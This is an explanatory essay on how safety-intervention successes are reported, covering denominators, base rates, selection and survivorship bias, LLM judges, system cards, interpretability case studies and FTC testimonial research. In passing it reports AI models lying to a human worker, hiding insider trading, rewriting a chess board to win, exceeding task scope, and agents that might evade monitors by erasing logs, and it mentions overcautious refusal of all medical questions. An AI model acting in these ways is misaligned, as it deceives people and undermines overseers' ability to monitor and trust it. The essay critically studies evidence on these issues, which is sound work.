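# Reporting the success of safety interventions: typical outcomes and showcase cases

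## What a report of success has to show

A safety intervention is anything people do to reduce a harm. An AI developer may change how it trains a model, filter dangerous requests or use a monitor to detect misbehaviour. A city may run a crime-prevention programme, and a health service may screen for cancer. People who run interventions often report their results by combining figures for a whole group of cases with a detailed account of one case that visibly went well. If the figures are complete, they describe the whole group, but readers need facts from outside the single case to judge how much it shows beyond itself.

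In an invented example, a company finds that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about doses of a common painkiller, and retrains it to stop this. Testers run the same 1,000 conversations before and after the retraining, and the number that end in a harmful reply falls from 60 to 45. The company announces "25% fewer harmful replies" and quotes one conversation in which the old version told the user to double the dose and the new version sends them to a pharmacist.

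The quoted conversation is a showcase case, meaning a single case that a report features because the intervention visibly worked in it. The denominator, which is the full number of cases from which the reported successes or failures came, is 1,000. Of these, 940 ended harmlessly before anyone retrained anything. Assume for the moment that none of the 940 went wrong afterwards. The conversations then divide like this:

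| Before the change | After the change | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 940 |
| harmful | harmful | 45 |
| harmful | harmless | 15 |

The typical outcome is what happens in most cases where people apply an intervention, including those where nothing changes. Here it is no change, since 985 of 1,000 conversations came out the same way twice, and 940 of those had nothing to repair. Of the 60 that had gone wrong, 45 went wrong again. The company took its showcase case from the other 15, the smallest row of the table.

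The assumption about the 940 matters because other changes could also produce totals of 60 and 45. The retrained chatbot might have repaired 25 conversations and made 10 harmless ones harmful or, at the extreme, repaired all 60 and made 45 others harmful. In every case, at least 895 conversations were harmless both times, so the typical outcome is still no change. But the number of repairs among the original 60 could be anything from 15 to 60. The company can find the exact number from its results for each conversation, but an outsider who has only the totals cannot.

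None of this counts against the training change. Like most preventive measures, a smoke alarm makes a difference only rarely, and people buy it for those occasions. But because the training change also rarely makes a difference, there is reason not to treat the showcase case as typical of its effects.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the whole relevant group, before anyone examines a particular case. In the test conversations, the old chatbot's base rate of harmful replies is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. It could be far lower in everyday conversations, most of which have nothing to do with painkillers.

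A comparison rate is how often the same outcome occurs without the intervention. The old chatbot's 6% can serve as one if nothing else changed between the two runs. If the company also installed a new filter that week, 6% can't serve as the comparison rate, because the filter alone could have changed the rate. Research on AI misuse makes this kind of comparison in uplift studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares how people perform a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as internet access alone.

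### Relative and absolute change

The fall from 60 to 45 has two standard descriptions. The relative change is the difference divided by the starting figure, (60 − 45) / 60 = 25%. The absolute change is the difference between the two rates, 6.0% − 4.5% = 1.5 percentage points, or 15 conversations in every 1,000. Both correctly describe the same result. The company could also announce that the share of harmless conversations rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, which sounds like a very small change, or that the intervention prevents one harmful reply in about every 67 conversations.

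The relative figure alone doesn't show how large the effect is, because it leaves out the base rate. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has collected medical examples of this. In one, from *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009), a British committee warned in 1995 that a new type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of thrombosis by 100%. The risk had gone from 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. In another, mammography screening is said to reduce deaths from breast cancer by 25%, which amounts to about 1 fewer death per 1,000 women. The invented chatbot's 25% amounts to 15 fewer harmful replies per 1,000 conversations, an absolute effect fifteen times as large.

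For this reason, *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) recommends absolute risks instead of relative ones. This seems right for advising patients, but the relative figure is useful for applying a test result to a setting with a different base rate. Suppose that harmful replies about painkillers occur in only 6 of every 100,000 everyday conversations. If the 25% reduction holds there too, the change prevents 1.5 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations, or 1,500 a month for a service that handles 100 million conversations a month. It may not hold, since users may phrase their questions quite differently from testers. A company can avoid choosing between the two figures by reporting both counts and the denominator, as in "60 in 1,000 before, 45 in 1,000 after". Readers can work out either figure from these, though they would need further calculation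 to estimate how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Three claims in one success story

A reader of the company's announcement might come away believing any of the following:

1. The training change can stop this kind of harmful reply.
2. It usually does.
3. It stopped the harmful reply in the quoted conversation.

The quoted conversation suggests all of them at once, yet each needs its own evidence.

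A single case is strong evidence that the change can work if the company documents the whole conversation, both replies, and which version of the chatbot produced each. A genuine case refutes only the view that success is impossible. Even the claim that the change can work is partly causal, because a conversation that would have gone right anyway is not an example of the change working.

The standard in medicine is higher. *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999) sets out the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane's distinction between efficacy, whether an intervention does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness, whether it does so in usual practice. Researchers test even efficacy in trials, with carefully diagnosed patients, doctors who follow a protocol, and a placebo group. By that standard, a showcase case is a reason to test whether an intervention can work, but does not establish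 that it can.

A good result under ideal circumstances also doesn't guarantee one in practice. Haynes notes that doctors can misdiagnose patients or prescribe the treatment wrongly, and that patients typically take less than half of what they are prescribed. A retrained chatbot can also do worse in practice than in testing, because testers may write short, clear questions while users ask theirs partway through a long conversation, write in another language, or leave out relevant facts.

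A report that claims the change usually works therefore has to give a denominator, meaning the total number of cases tested, and the result for every one of them, including failures. Those cases have to resemble the ones in which people will rely on the chatbot. If the report features only some cases, it also has to state its selection rule, which is the procedure used to choose them.

The word "usually" can also mislead. The retrained chatbot replies harmlessly in 95.5% of the test conversations, but the chatbot already did so in 94% of them before retraining. A claim about how often the training change works should therefore cover only the 60 conversations in which the chatbot originally replied harmfully. According to the table, the change failed in 45 of those, so it does not usually work. It may still be well worth having, because effectiveness in Cochrane's sense requires more good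 than harm overall, and an intervention can meet that requirement while failing in most of the cases that need it.

To show that retraining caused the success in the quoted conversation, a report also needs evidence of what would have happened without it. Chatbots usually compose their replies partly at random, so the same question can get a harmful reply on one run and a harmless one on the next. Suppose the old version gave the quoted user dangerous advice only half the time. Then running the old version again after the bad reply would have produced a good one half the time, and the company could have printed the same pair without any retraining.

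To credit the change with this particular success, the testers would have to run the same conversation many times on both versions and compare how often each goes wrong. If the old version went wrong in 98 runs out of 100 and the new one in 2, the claim would be about as secure as a causal claim about a single conversation can be. Chatbot testers can do this easily, unlike doctors, who can rarely find out how the same patient would have fared untreated, so leaving it out of a report is harder to excuse. Totals can't replace this test, because a fair comparison over 1,000 conversations may show that the change prevented about 15 harmful replies without identifying the conversations in which it did so.

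Cochrane also asked "Is it worth it?", and that question applies here too. A chatbot that refused to discuss medicine at all would give dangerous advice about painkillers in 0 out of 1,000 conversations, but it would also turn away everyone with a legitimate medical question.

### How AI developers test and report

The company's test is an evaluation, a term Bengio and colleagues use for any systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. How often a test finds harmful replies depends on where its conversations come from. OpenAI's report on *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes an evaluation set "representative of challenging examples from production data", meaning hard cases from real use. For one test in the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI started from a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations and kept, for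 each category of harm, the 200 that an automated moderation tool scored highest. This is sensible practice, since a developer learns little about harmful replies from harmless requests, but it means that harmful replies should be less common in ordinary use than in the test.

In a red-team exercise, people or programs try to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Sources differ on whether this is a kind of evaluation. The definition that Bengio and colleagues give is broad enough to include it, whereas NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI institutes, leaves red-teaming out of its best-practice guidance on evaluations. Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because the questions in a fixed evaluation stay the same whatever the chatbot replies, while a red-teamer who fails can reword the request and try again. Red-team results are usually summarised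 as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a person or program judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Success here means success for the attacker, so a lower rate is better for safety.

A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether a response counts as a success or a failure. Human judges cannot read everything in a large test, and Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, call judges built from large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) "the primary way to evaluate safety at scale". *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes how a powerful language model receives written judging instructions and applies them to another model's output. The verdict may be a score, a label or a ranking, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). OpenAI's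 automated grader for GPT-4.5 checked whether a reply was free of unsafe content and whether the model had complied with harmless requests. The second check would catch the chatbot that refuses to discuss medicine.

The 60 and the 45 in the invented example are the numbers of replies that a judge flagged as harmful. Suppose that the judge catches every harmful reply but also flags 2 in every 100 harmless ones. The true counts would then be about 41 before the change and 26 after it. The absolute fall would barely change, but the relative fall would grow from a quarter to more than a third. A judge can also miss harmful replies. If it misses those written in polite language, any training change that made the chatbot more polite would look more effective than it was.

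Developers publish most such results in system cards, which report tests of a model at release. System cards grew out of model cards, which date from 2018 and each cover a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system, from data to finished product, and not just in the model. Developers write these cards about their own products, although some of OpenAI's include summaries of evaluations by outside assessors.

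A card can supply much of what a showcase case lacks. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarises the company's cards, reports results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026. Testers asked it to carry out 112 harmful tasks on a computer, and it refused 82.6% of them, compared with 58.9% for its predecessor, Claude Haiku 4.5. It also responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections, which is a zero-failure result, meaning that the unwanted behaviour never appeared. Both results include the number of requests tested, and the one on computer tasks also includes an earlier rate for comparison. But that rate comes from an older model, and developers change many things between models, so the gap of nearly 24 percentage points reflects the new model as a whole. Crediting a particular safety intervention with the gap would require a test of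 two versions that differ only in that intervention.

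## How successful cases are chosen, and what a chosen case can prove

The company in the invented example had 1,000 test conversations and printed one. It had at least 15 repaired conversations to choose from, but even a much weaker training change would probably have produced at least one. Readers who see only the printed conversation therefore cannot tell whether the change was weak or strong.

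### The arithmetic of selection

If a method succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of having at least one success to show is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a method works 2% of the time and a developer tries it 200 times, the developer has a 98% chance of getting at least one success to display, since 0.98^200 is about 0.018. If the method works 20% of the time, the chance is practically 100%.

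A likelihood ratio measures how far evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first divided by its probability under the second. For the displayed success, the ratio is 1 / 0.982, or about 1.02. A reader who began by thinking success rates of 2% and 20% equally likely should now give the 20% rate a probability of 50.4%. If a single case drawn at random is a success, the ratio is 20% / 2% = 10, and the same reader should give the 20% rate a probability of 91%.

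| Attempts | Chance of a success to show, 2% method | Chance of a success to show, 20% method | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 4.9 |
| 50 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% | 1.02 |

Readers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell which row applies. Learning that there were 200 mostly shows them that the case isn't useful evidence about the success rate. The number of successes would help far more, because the 2% method should produce about 4 in 200 and the 20% method about 40, and chance would almost never make one result look like the other.

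The formula overstates the chance of having a success to show when attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose one method works perfectly in one hospital in 50 and another in one hospital in five, and neither works anywhere else. If each developer makes all 200 attempts in a single hospital, their chances of having a success to show are 2% and 20%. A displayed success is then as informative about the method as a success in a randomly chosen attempt. Two hundred rewordings of one question to a chatbot may be more like this than like 200 independent attempts.

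Developers tend to publish their best success, and the best of many attempts looks better than the best of a few. If the quality of results follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 about 2.7. So an impressive case may come from a good method or from many attempts.

### Where selection enters

A developer can make 200 attempts just by running 40 prompts five times each. Choosing among the five runs of one prompt exploits the randomness in a chatbot's replies, while choosing among the 40 prompts exploits real differences between them, since an intervention can work reliably on one kind of request and never on another. A prompt chosen as a showcase may therefore succeed on every run and still be untypical.

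The choice of measure adds further chances of finding an apparent success. A tester who checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, has a 40% chance of finding at least one improvement. A generous definition of success also makes successes easier to find. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss a study of whether AI models cheat when they play chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, but the study's definition of a hack also included merely unexpected moves. They point out that a model that makes an unexpected move may just be playing badly.

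Selection also happens between projects, when a laboratory tries several interventions and writes up the one that worked, or when journals prefer positive results. The researchers who write the paper may not know about this selection. The science writer Martin Gardner made this point about experiments on extra-sensory perception. He imagined a hundred psychology professors who each test a subject for telepathy and give up when the results disappoint. If half of the remaining subjects do well by luck in each session, one or two remain after six sessions. A professor with such a subject writes an enthusiastic paper, unaware of the other 99 projects.

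Gardner's story is an example of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from what survived some process of elimination. This can happen even when nobody picks flattering cases. Mutual funds that do badly tend to close, so an average over surviving funds leaves out many of the worst results. Elton, Gruber and Blake estimated in 1996 that this made the performance of American funds look better by 0.9% a year. In the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald had to estimate how vulnerable each part of an aircraft was from the damage on planes that had returned. Few of those planes had been hit in a vital part, because many planes hit there never came back. Safety monitoring has a similar problem, since nobody can describe an attack that got past the monitor unnoticed.

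### A case-study paper that disclosed its selection

Researchers sometimes have to select cases, and they can tell readers when they have done so. A prominent example comes from interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model between the prompt and the reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their method inspects a model and does not by itself reduce harm, but safety researchers hope to use such tools to catch reasoning that a model's replies conceal.

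The researchers first train a more readable substitute for parts of the model. It contains 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the next word. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or activating features in the original model. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained an intermediate step through Texas, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

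Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "success cases" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Readers learn more about the method's reliability from that estimate than they would have from another ten examples. The estimate is rough, though. They say the rate is hard to quantify, they judged for themselves what was "satisfying", and they give no count of prompts with the estimate.

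The researchers' figure for rhyming poems is harder to interpret. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" can become active before the second line begins, which suggests that the model plans its rhymes. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. They note that Haiku may not always plan, or that their tool may have missed the relevant features in the other half. The figure therefore measures how often the tool found signs of planning, and Haiku may plan more often than that.

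The method fails on some kinds of prompt much more than on others. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it gives little insight in these cases:

- The prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens (words or parts of words).
- The model goes through a long chain of internal reasoning.
- The prompt contains obscure names or disguised wording.
- The answer does not turn on any single word.
- The model merely copies a word from earlier in the text.
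- The researchers want to know why the model did not do something, such as refuse a harmful request.

An auditor might want to know why a model gave a dangerous answer instead of refusing. If the prompt was long and its wording was deliberately garbled, the case falls under three of the six headings, and the success rate for such work is probably well below a quarter. When the same team tried a scrambled request for password-stealing software, which Haiku refused, nearly every node in the graph stood for something the substitute had failed to reproduce.

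The individual cases are stronger evidence than this might suggest, because the researchers tried to choose each case before running its validation experiments. If they did, they could not have picked cases because validation succeeded, and the experiments tested each explanation fairly. They also reported an unsuccessful experiment, in which activating features for unknown names failed to make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan.

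They sometimes also give a full count. One chapter studies a model that other researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of earning high scores by exploiting known biases in the automated scorers used in training. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short prompts laid out as a dialogue, but in only 1 of the same 100 prompts without that layout. This count shows that the feature is nearly always active in dialogue, which a single transcript could not establish.

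Public summaries do not always convey disclosures of this kind clearly. Anthropic's public announcement described the work as studies of simple tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". "Representative" can mean only that each task is an example of a behaviour, but a reader might well take it to mean typical, which the paper disclaims. Later work may give a better idea of how dependable the method is. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Repeating a published example can confirm that it is genuine, but researchers have to apply the method to prompts that were not chosen for their results to learn how often it works.

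### What case studies are good for

Lindsey and colleagues are unapologetic about choosing their cases. They compare their tools to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries people make with it, and they think qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method's value. By that standard, a tool can be valuable even if most uses of it reveal little of interest.

This argument holds only if users can tell the method's successes from its failures and can tolerate the failures. An interpretability researcher who gets an unreadable graph usually knows it and has lost an hour or so. But a filter that stops one dangerous request in four lets the other three through, and its operator may never find out. A low success rate is therefore a much less serious objection to a tool for making discoveries than to a protection that people rely on every time.

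A single case also refutes the claim that something never happens, but this matters only if people believed the claim. Single cases tend to be more useful for warning about a failure than for promoting an intervention. One authenticated case of an AI agent deceiving its user disproves the claim that agents never do so, which a developer may have relied on when building a product. One conversation repaired by retraining disproves only the claim that retraining never helps, which hardly anyone believes.

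Case studies have two further advantages over totals. They can suggest how an intervention works, as the step through Texas suggested how Haiku found its answer. Other researchers can test the suggestion on new cases. Case studies also contain details that outsiders can check, such as what a tester typed and who took which step.

Brinkerhoff (2003), in *The Success Case Method*, sets out a way to evaluate training programmes by studying unusual cases, including successes that are small or rare. Evaluators define what would count as a success, identify the participants who achieved it, interview them about how they did so, and report the results to the organisation. The survey can be very short, because it only has to separate the participants who report the most success from those who report the least. According to BetterEvaluation's *Success case method*, the purpose is to learn how well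 a programme works when it does work, and evaluators deliberately set aside its average performance.

The reasoning behind this is partly economic. NNLM (2014), a network of American medical libraries, points out that the contributions of a few participants can sometimes justify the cost of a whole programme. Suppose that training 50 people costs $50,000, that five of them each save their employer $20,000, and that the other 45 change nothing. The typical outcome is no change, yet the programme saves $100,000, twice its cost. Global Family Research Project's *The Success Case Method* adds a practical reason. If 5 participants out of 50 do markedly well, studying closely what they do may help those who are struggling.

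This method differs from a collection of testimonials because evaluators must confirm a participant's claims before reporting a success story, and because the survey lets them estimate what share of participants succeeded. In BetterEvaluation's *Lessons from a trial of the Success Case Method*, which concerns a project with American aid funding, the survey also covers participants' supervisors, so the evaluators need not rely on self-reports alone. Brinkerhoff has sometimes had to do without a survey. In *The Success Case Method*, he recalls going straight to interviews with participants because a client needed results quickly. Evaluators can find genuine successes this way, but they can't tell how rare those successes are.

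Even with the survey, the method provides only weak evidence that the intervention caused the success, because participants who do well may already have had more helpful managers or more experience. Comparing the best cases with the worst can reveal these differences, but evaluators still lack a success rate for people who didn't take part.

The chatbot company could adopt the useful part of this with almost no extra work, because it has already run all 1,000 conversations. It could print one of the 15 repaired conversations beside one of the 45 that still went wrong, give both counts, and say how it picked the two examples.

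### Anecdotes about scheming

The dispute over chosen cases in AI safety has been sharpest over scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The vivid cases here usually show a system behaving badly, but the same arithmetic applies. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs will almost certainly appear at least once in 200 runs.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Those signs allow more than 17,000 ordered pairs, so over several years some were bound to look apt by luck. The ape researchers wrote down the most impressive pairs without asking how many to expect by chance.

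The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. From the full record, Terrace could calculate frequencies. He could also see that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs, which had not been apparent from the anecdotes. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

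One of the AI cases that Summerfield and colleagues criticise comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. In the popular version, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, and that the prompts are not public. The lie may still be real, but these facts make the case much weaker evidence that a model would come up with such a plan unaided. The case also shows why details matter, since critics could not have made this objection to a bare percentage.

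Researchers who reported that a model concealed insider trading in a simulated company called their result an existence proof and declined to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in practice. Summerfield and colleagues note that such caveats do not stop others from citing a finding as firmer than it is. They want researchers to keep using examples, which they consider informative, but also to report how often the behaviour appeared and describe the circumstances clearly.

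They also answer the objection that anecdotes are enough for someone worried about the worst case. They argue that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and that only repetition can show which. This argument is persuasive about intentions but less persuasive about risk. If a model takes a harmful action at random once in 10,000 runs, the action will happen about 100 times a day in a service with a million runs a day. An operator has to deal with those cases whether or not they reflect a stable tendency. But the operator also needs to know the rate, so the worst-case argument supports the demand for frequencies.

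A related objection is that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes influence the assessment of evidence invites groupthink, though they accept that early, less rigorous publication is sometimes warranted when models change every few months. Their reply seems right about belief, but a government can consider an event unlikely and still prepare for it. Justifying a cheap precaution requires weaker evidence than claiming that models scheme.

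They too argue from chosen examples in their own paper. They acknowledge that their criticisms do not apply to every study and that most of the papers include descriptive statistics, but they do not count how many rest mainly on anecdotes. They make a strong case that the problem exists, but their examples do not show how common it is.

### Collections of incidents and reports of stopped misuse

Collecting more cases does not by itself solve the selection problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for its Frontier Risk Report. The catalogue contains 44 incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report dates from May 2026, and Anthropic, Google,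 Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models.

METR is open about where the incidents came from, and each source has its own selection rule:

| Source | Incidents | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | the most interesting, after a "quick and ad-hoc review" |
| Public documents | 24 | every individual incident with enough detail that an AI search agent found |
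| Companies in the assessment | 2 | whatever the companies shared anonymously |

The 18 solutions came from more than 100 that METR judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that describes its incidents in detail supplies more entries than one that doesn't publish them, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

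METR found both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond the scope of its task, in 25 of the 44 incidents (57%). This percentage is a poor guide to the proportion among all incidents. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, which probably made the catalogue look worse than the average incident. Incidents that companies concealed or failed to notice could have the opposite effect, and METR says that it cannot rule out much more severe ones. The catalogue can't show which effect is larger.

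Survivorship bias matters most for METR's conclusion that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. METR concludes this because no agent in those incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to end up in the catalogue, so the finding, though reassuring about the known incidents, is weak evidence about any others.

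The catalogue is more reliable as evidence that such incidents can happen. METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes that most of the 24 public incidents occurred in real use. One of the main complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*, that researchers write contrived scenarios which steer a model towards the bad behaviour, therefore doesn't apply to them. The incidents are evidence that agents also defy their users outside such scenarios, though they don't show how often this happens per task.

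Changes in the number of recorded incidents need similar care. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 entries added between February and April 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and warns that not all of them describe events from those months. The count depends on press coverage and the editors' time as well as on what AI systems did.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. These are closer to the showcase cases of the previous section, because the intervention is the developer's own detection and enforcement, and each case is one in which it worked. Such an account can teach other companies what to look for, and it proves that detection is possible. But a developer that describes ten stopped operations may have stopped ten out of 12 or ten out of 1,000, and readers cannot tell which from the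 descriptions. Calculating the success rate of detection requires the total amount of misuse, including misuse that nobody noticed. Dividing by the total number of users gives only the share of users whom the developer caught.

A developer can only estimate how much misuse it failed to notice. It can have staff imitate misuse without warning the detection team, and record how many attempts the team catches. It can also compare two detection systems that work separately. Suppose that one flags 40 misused accounts, the other flags 50, and 20 accounts appear on both lists. The second system caught half of the accounts that the first one found. If it also caught half of all misused accounts, the total is about 100. The two systems together found 70, so about 30 escaped both. This calculation assumes that an account that evades one system is not more likely to evade the other. Skilled attackers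 probably evade both, in which case more than 30 accounts were missed.

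## What readers conclude from a vivid case

A single chosen success is weak evidence of how often an intervention works, but readers may not treat it as weak. The most direct experiments on this come from advertising, where the equivalent of a showcase case is the testimonial, a customer's account of what a product did for them. In the early 2000s, Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis submitted two studies commissioned by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising. The studies tested whether readers take the results in testimonials as typical and whether a disclaimer changes their minds.

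### A booklet of 18 testimonials

*The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (Hastak and Mazis, 2003) reports interviews in seven shopping malls with 200 users of dietary supplements. All had breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain, and 80% were 60 or older, like the advertised supplement's intended customers. One group read only a letter that praised the supplement in general terms. The other five read the letter and a three-page booklet of 18 testimonials from people who credited the supplement with relieving such complaints.

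Four of these five groups each saw a different boxed disclaimer in bold 14-point type at the bottom of every page. The long version, at four lines, warned that the testimonials did not imply similar results for others and added that the company made no medical claims. A short version kept only the warning about results. The third said that the testimonials came from "a few people" and that readers were "not likely to have similar results". The fourth said that the testimonials did not prove that the product worked.

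Interviewers then asked how many people who try the supplement would improve. Answers ranged from "all" to "none", and the table gives the share of each group that answered "about half" or more.

| What people read | Breathing | Energy | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 12% | 29% | 12% |
| Booklet, no disclaimer | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| Booklet, long disclaimer | 76% | 97% | 82% |
| Booklet, short disclaimer | 71% | 82% | 76% |
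| Booklet, "a few people" | 74% | 86% | 71% |
| Booklet, "do not prove" | 71% | 74% | 68% |

The testimonials had a large effect, and none of the disclaimers reduced it by a statistically significant amount. As Hastak and Mazis point out, groups of about 35 people are too small to reveal modest differences. A drop from 71% to 55%, for example, would probably not have been statistically significant. But the table shows little sign of a benefit that the study was too small to detect. The share was lower with a disclaimer than with the plain booklet in only three of the 12 comparisons, all three about pain.

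Many readers seem to have paid the disclaimers little attention. Of the 132 people shown a disclaimer, only one mentioned it when asked what ideas the booklet communicated. When interviewers asked about it directly, the share who could give its gist ranged from 27% to 48% across groups. The booklet's 18 testimonials were also a lot for a short disclaimer to counteract, and Hastak and Mazis caution that an advertisement with fewer might produce different findings.

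### Telling readers the average

The second study was much larger and included a different kind of disclaimer, which stated what the average customer achieved. For *Effects of Consumer Testimonials in Weight Loss, Dietary Supplement and Business Opportunity*, Hastak and Mazis (2004) conducted 1,624 interviews in malls in 12 parts of the United States. Each person read a one-page advertisement for an invented brand of weight-loss programme, cholesterol supplement or vending-machine business. Interviewers chose plausible customers, such as people who had used a weight-loss product and had dieted or tried to lose weight in the past year.

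The weight-loss advertisement contained five testimonials. The customers had lost between 24 and 36 pounds in one version and between 48 and 72 in another. Some readers saw no disclaimer. Others saw a disclaimer in bold red type: "Results not typical", the warning about "a few people", or "The average WeightGuard user loses about 10 pounds in three months".

Interviewers took the page away, then asked readers how much weight it had suggested new users would lose in three months, and how many new users could expect to lose that much. Later they asked what readers themselves thought the average loss was. Each figure below comes from a group of 62 to 68 people.

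| Disclaimer | 24–36 lb ad: suggests that half or more will lose at least 24 lb | 48–72 lb ad: suggests that half or more will lose at least 48 lb | 24–36 lb ad: reader expects an average of 20 lb or more | 48–72 lb ad: reader expects an average of 20 lb or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 36% | 67% | 87% |
| "Results not typical" | 44% | 28% | 66% | 83% |
| "A few people" | 38% | 23% | 64% | 81% |
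| Average of 10 lb | 26% | 3% | 46% | 42% |

The stated average worked much better than the two general warnings. It worked most clearly with the more extravagant testimonials, cutting the share of people who took them as typical from 36% to 3%. With the milder testimonials the share fell from 40% to 26%, but in groups of this size a 14-point drop could be due to chance.

The last two columns look less encouraging. More than 40% of readers who had seen a stated average of 10 pounds still expected an average of at least 20. Hastak and Mazis treat this as a limit on what the disclaimer achieved, but their control group suggests a milder reading. That group saw testimonials that mentioned no amounts, and 50% of it also expected an average loss of at least 20 pounds. The stated average therefore seems to have removed roughly what the impressive numbers had added, but not the optimism that readers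 already had or took from enthusiastic customers in general.

For the other two products, one well-chosen testimonial apparently influenced readers as much as five did. When an advertisement carried a single testimonial from someone whose cholesterol had fallen by 60 points, 33% of readers said it promised that result to at least half of new users. When it carried five testimonials, with falls of between 54 and 66 points, 33% said it promised at least half of new users a fall of at least 54 points. For the vending-machine business, the figures were 40% with one testimonial and 33% with five.

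When the company claimed that its supplement lowered cholesterol by 60 points, 65% of readers took this to be true of at least half of new users, about twice as many as with the single testimonial. For the business, the gap was small, with 48% for the company's claim and 40% for the testimonial. So readers can infer a general claim from a single case even if the publisher never makes that claim, though fewer do so than when the publisher states it outright.

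"Results not typical" had no significant effect on these readings either. Among people who read testimonials of falls between 30 and 90 points, 71% of those who saw the disclaimer expected new users to achieve a fall of 30 points or more, compared with 38% of those who didn't see it. The disclaimer is very unlikely to have caused this difference. The two groups probably differed in some other way, so the pattern across many groups is more reliable than any single number.

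### From disclaimers to expected results

Advertisers had been relying on such disclaimers since 1980. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009) recount that the 1980 version let advertisers use an unrepresentative testimonial if they stated either what performance buyers should generally expect or that the customer's experience had limited applicability to others. The second statement became a safe harbour, protecting advertisers who used it from enforcement, and "results not typical" became a stock phrase.

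The Commission withdrew that protection in its 2009 revision, citing both experiments. Advertisers may still print the phrase, but they are now responsible if the ad misleads readers.

Nearly everyone who commented on the proposal opposed some part of it. Trade associations argued that two studies of printed advertisements could not support a policy for all media, and that consumers understand testimonials as aspirational. They also argued that many participants in the studies had noticed a claim that the results were typical but had not believed it. One law firm submitted a telephone survey in which most people expected their own results to differ from those in a testimonial.

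The Commission found the survey unconvincing. The callers had asked about testimonials without showing any, and had not checked whether people wanted to lose weight. Even so, 31% of those asked about weight-loss programmes expected to do at least as well as the person in the testimonial. The Commission added that the law concerns the message consumers take from an advertisement.

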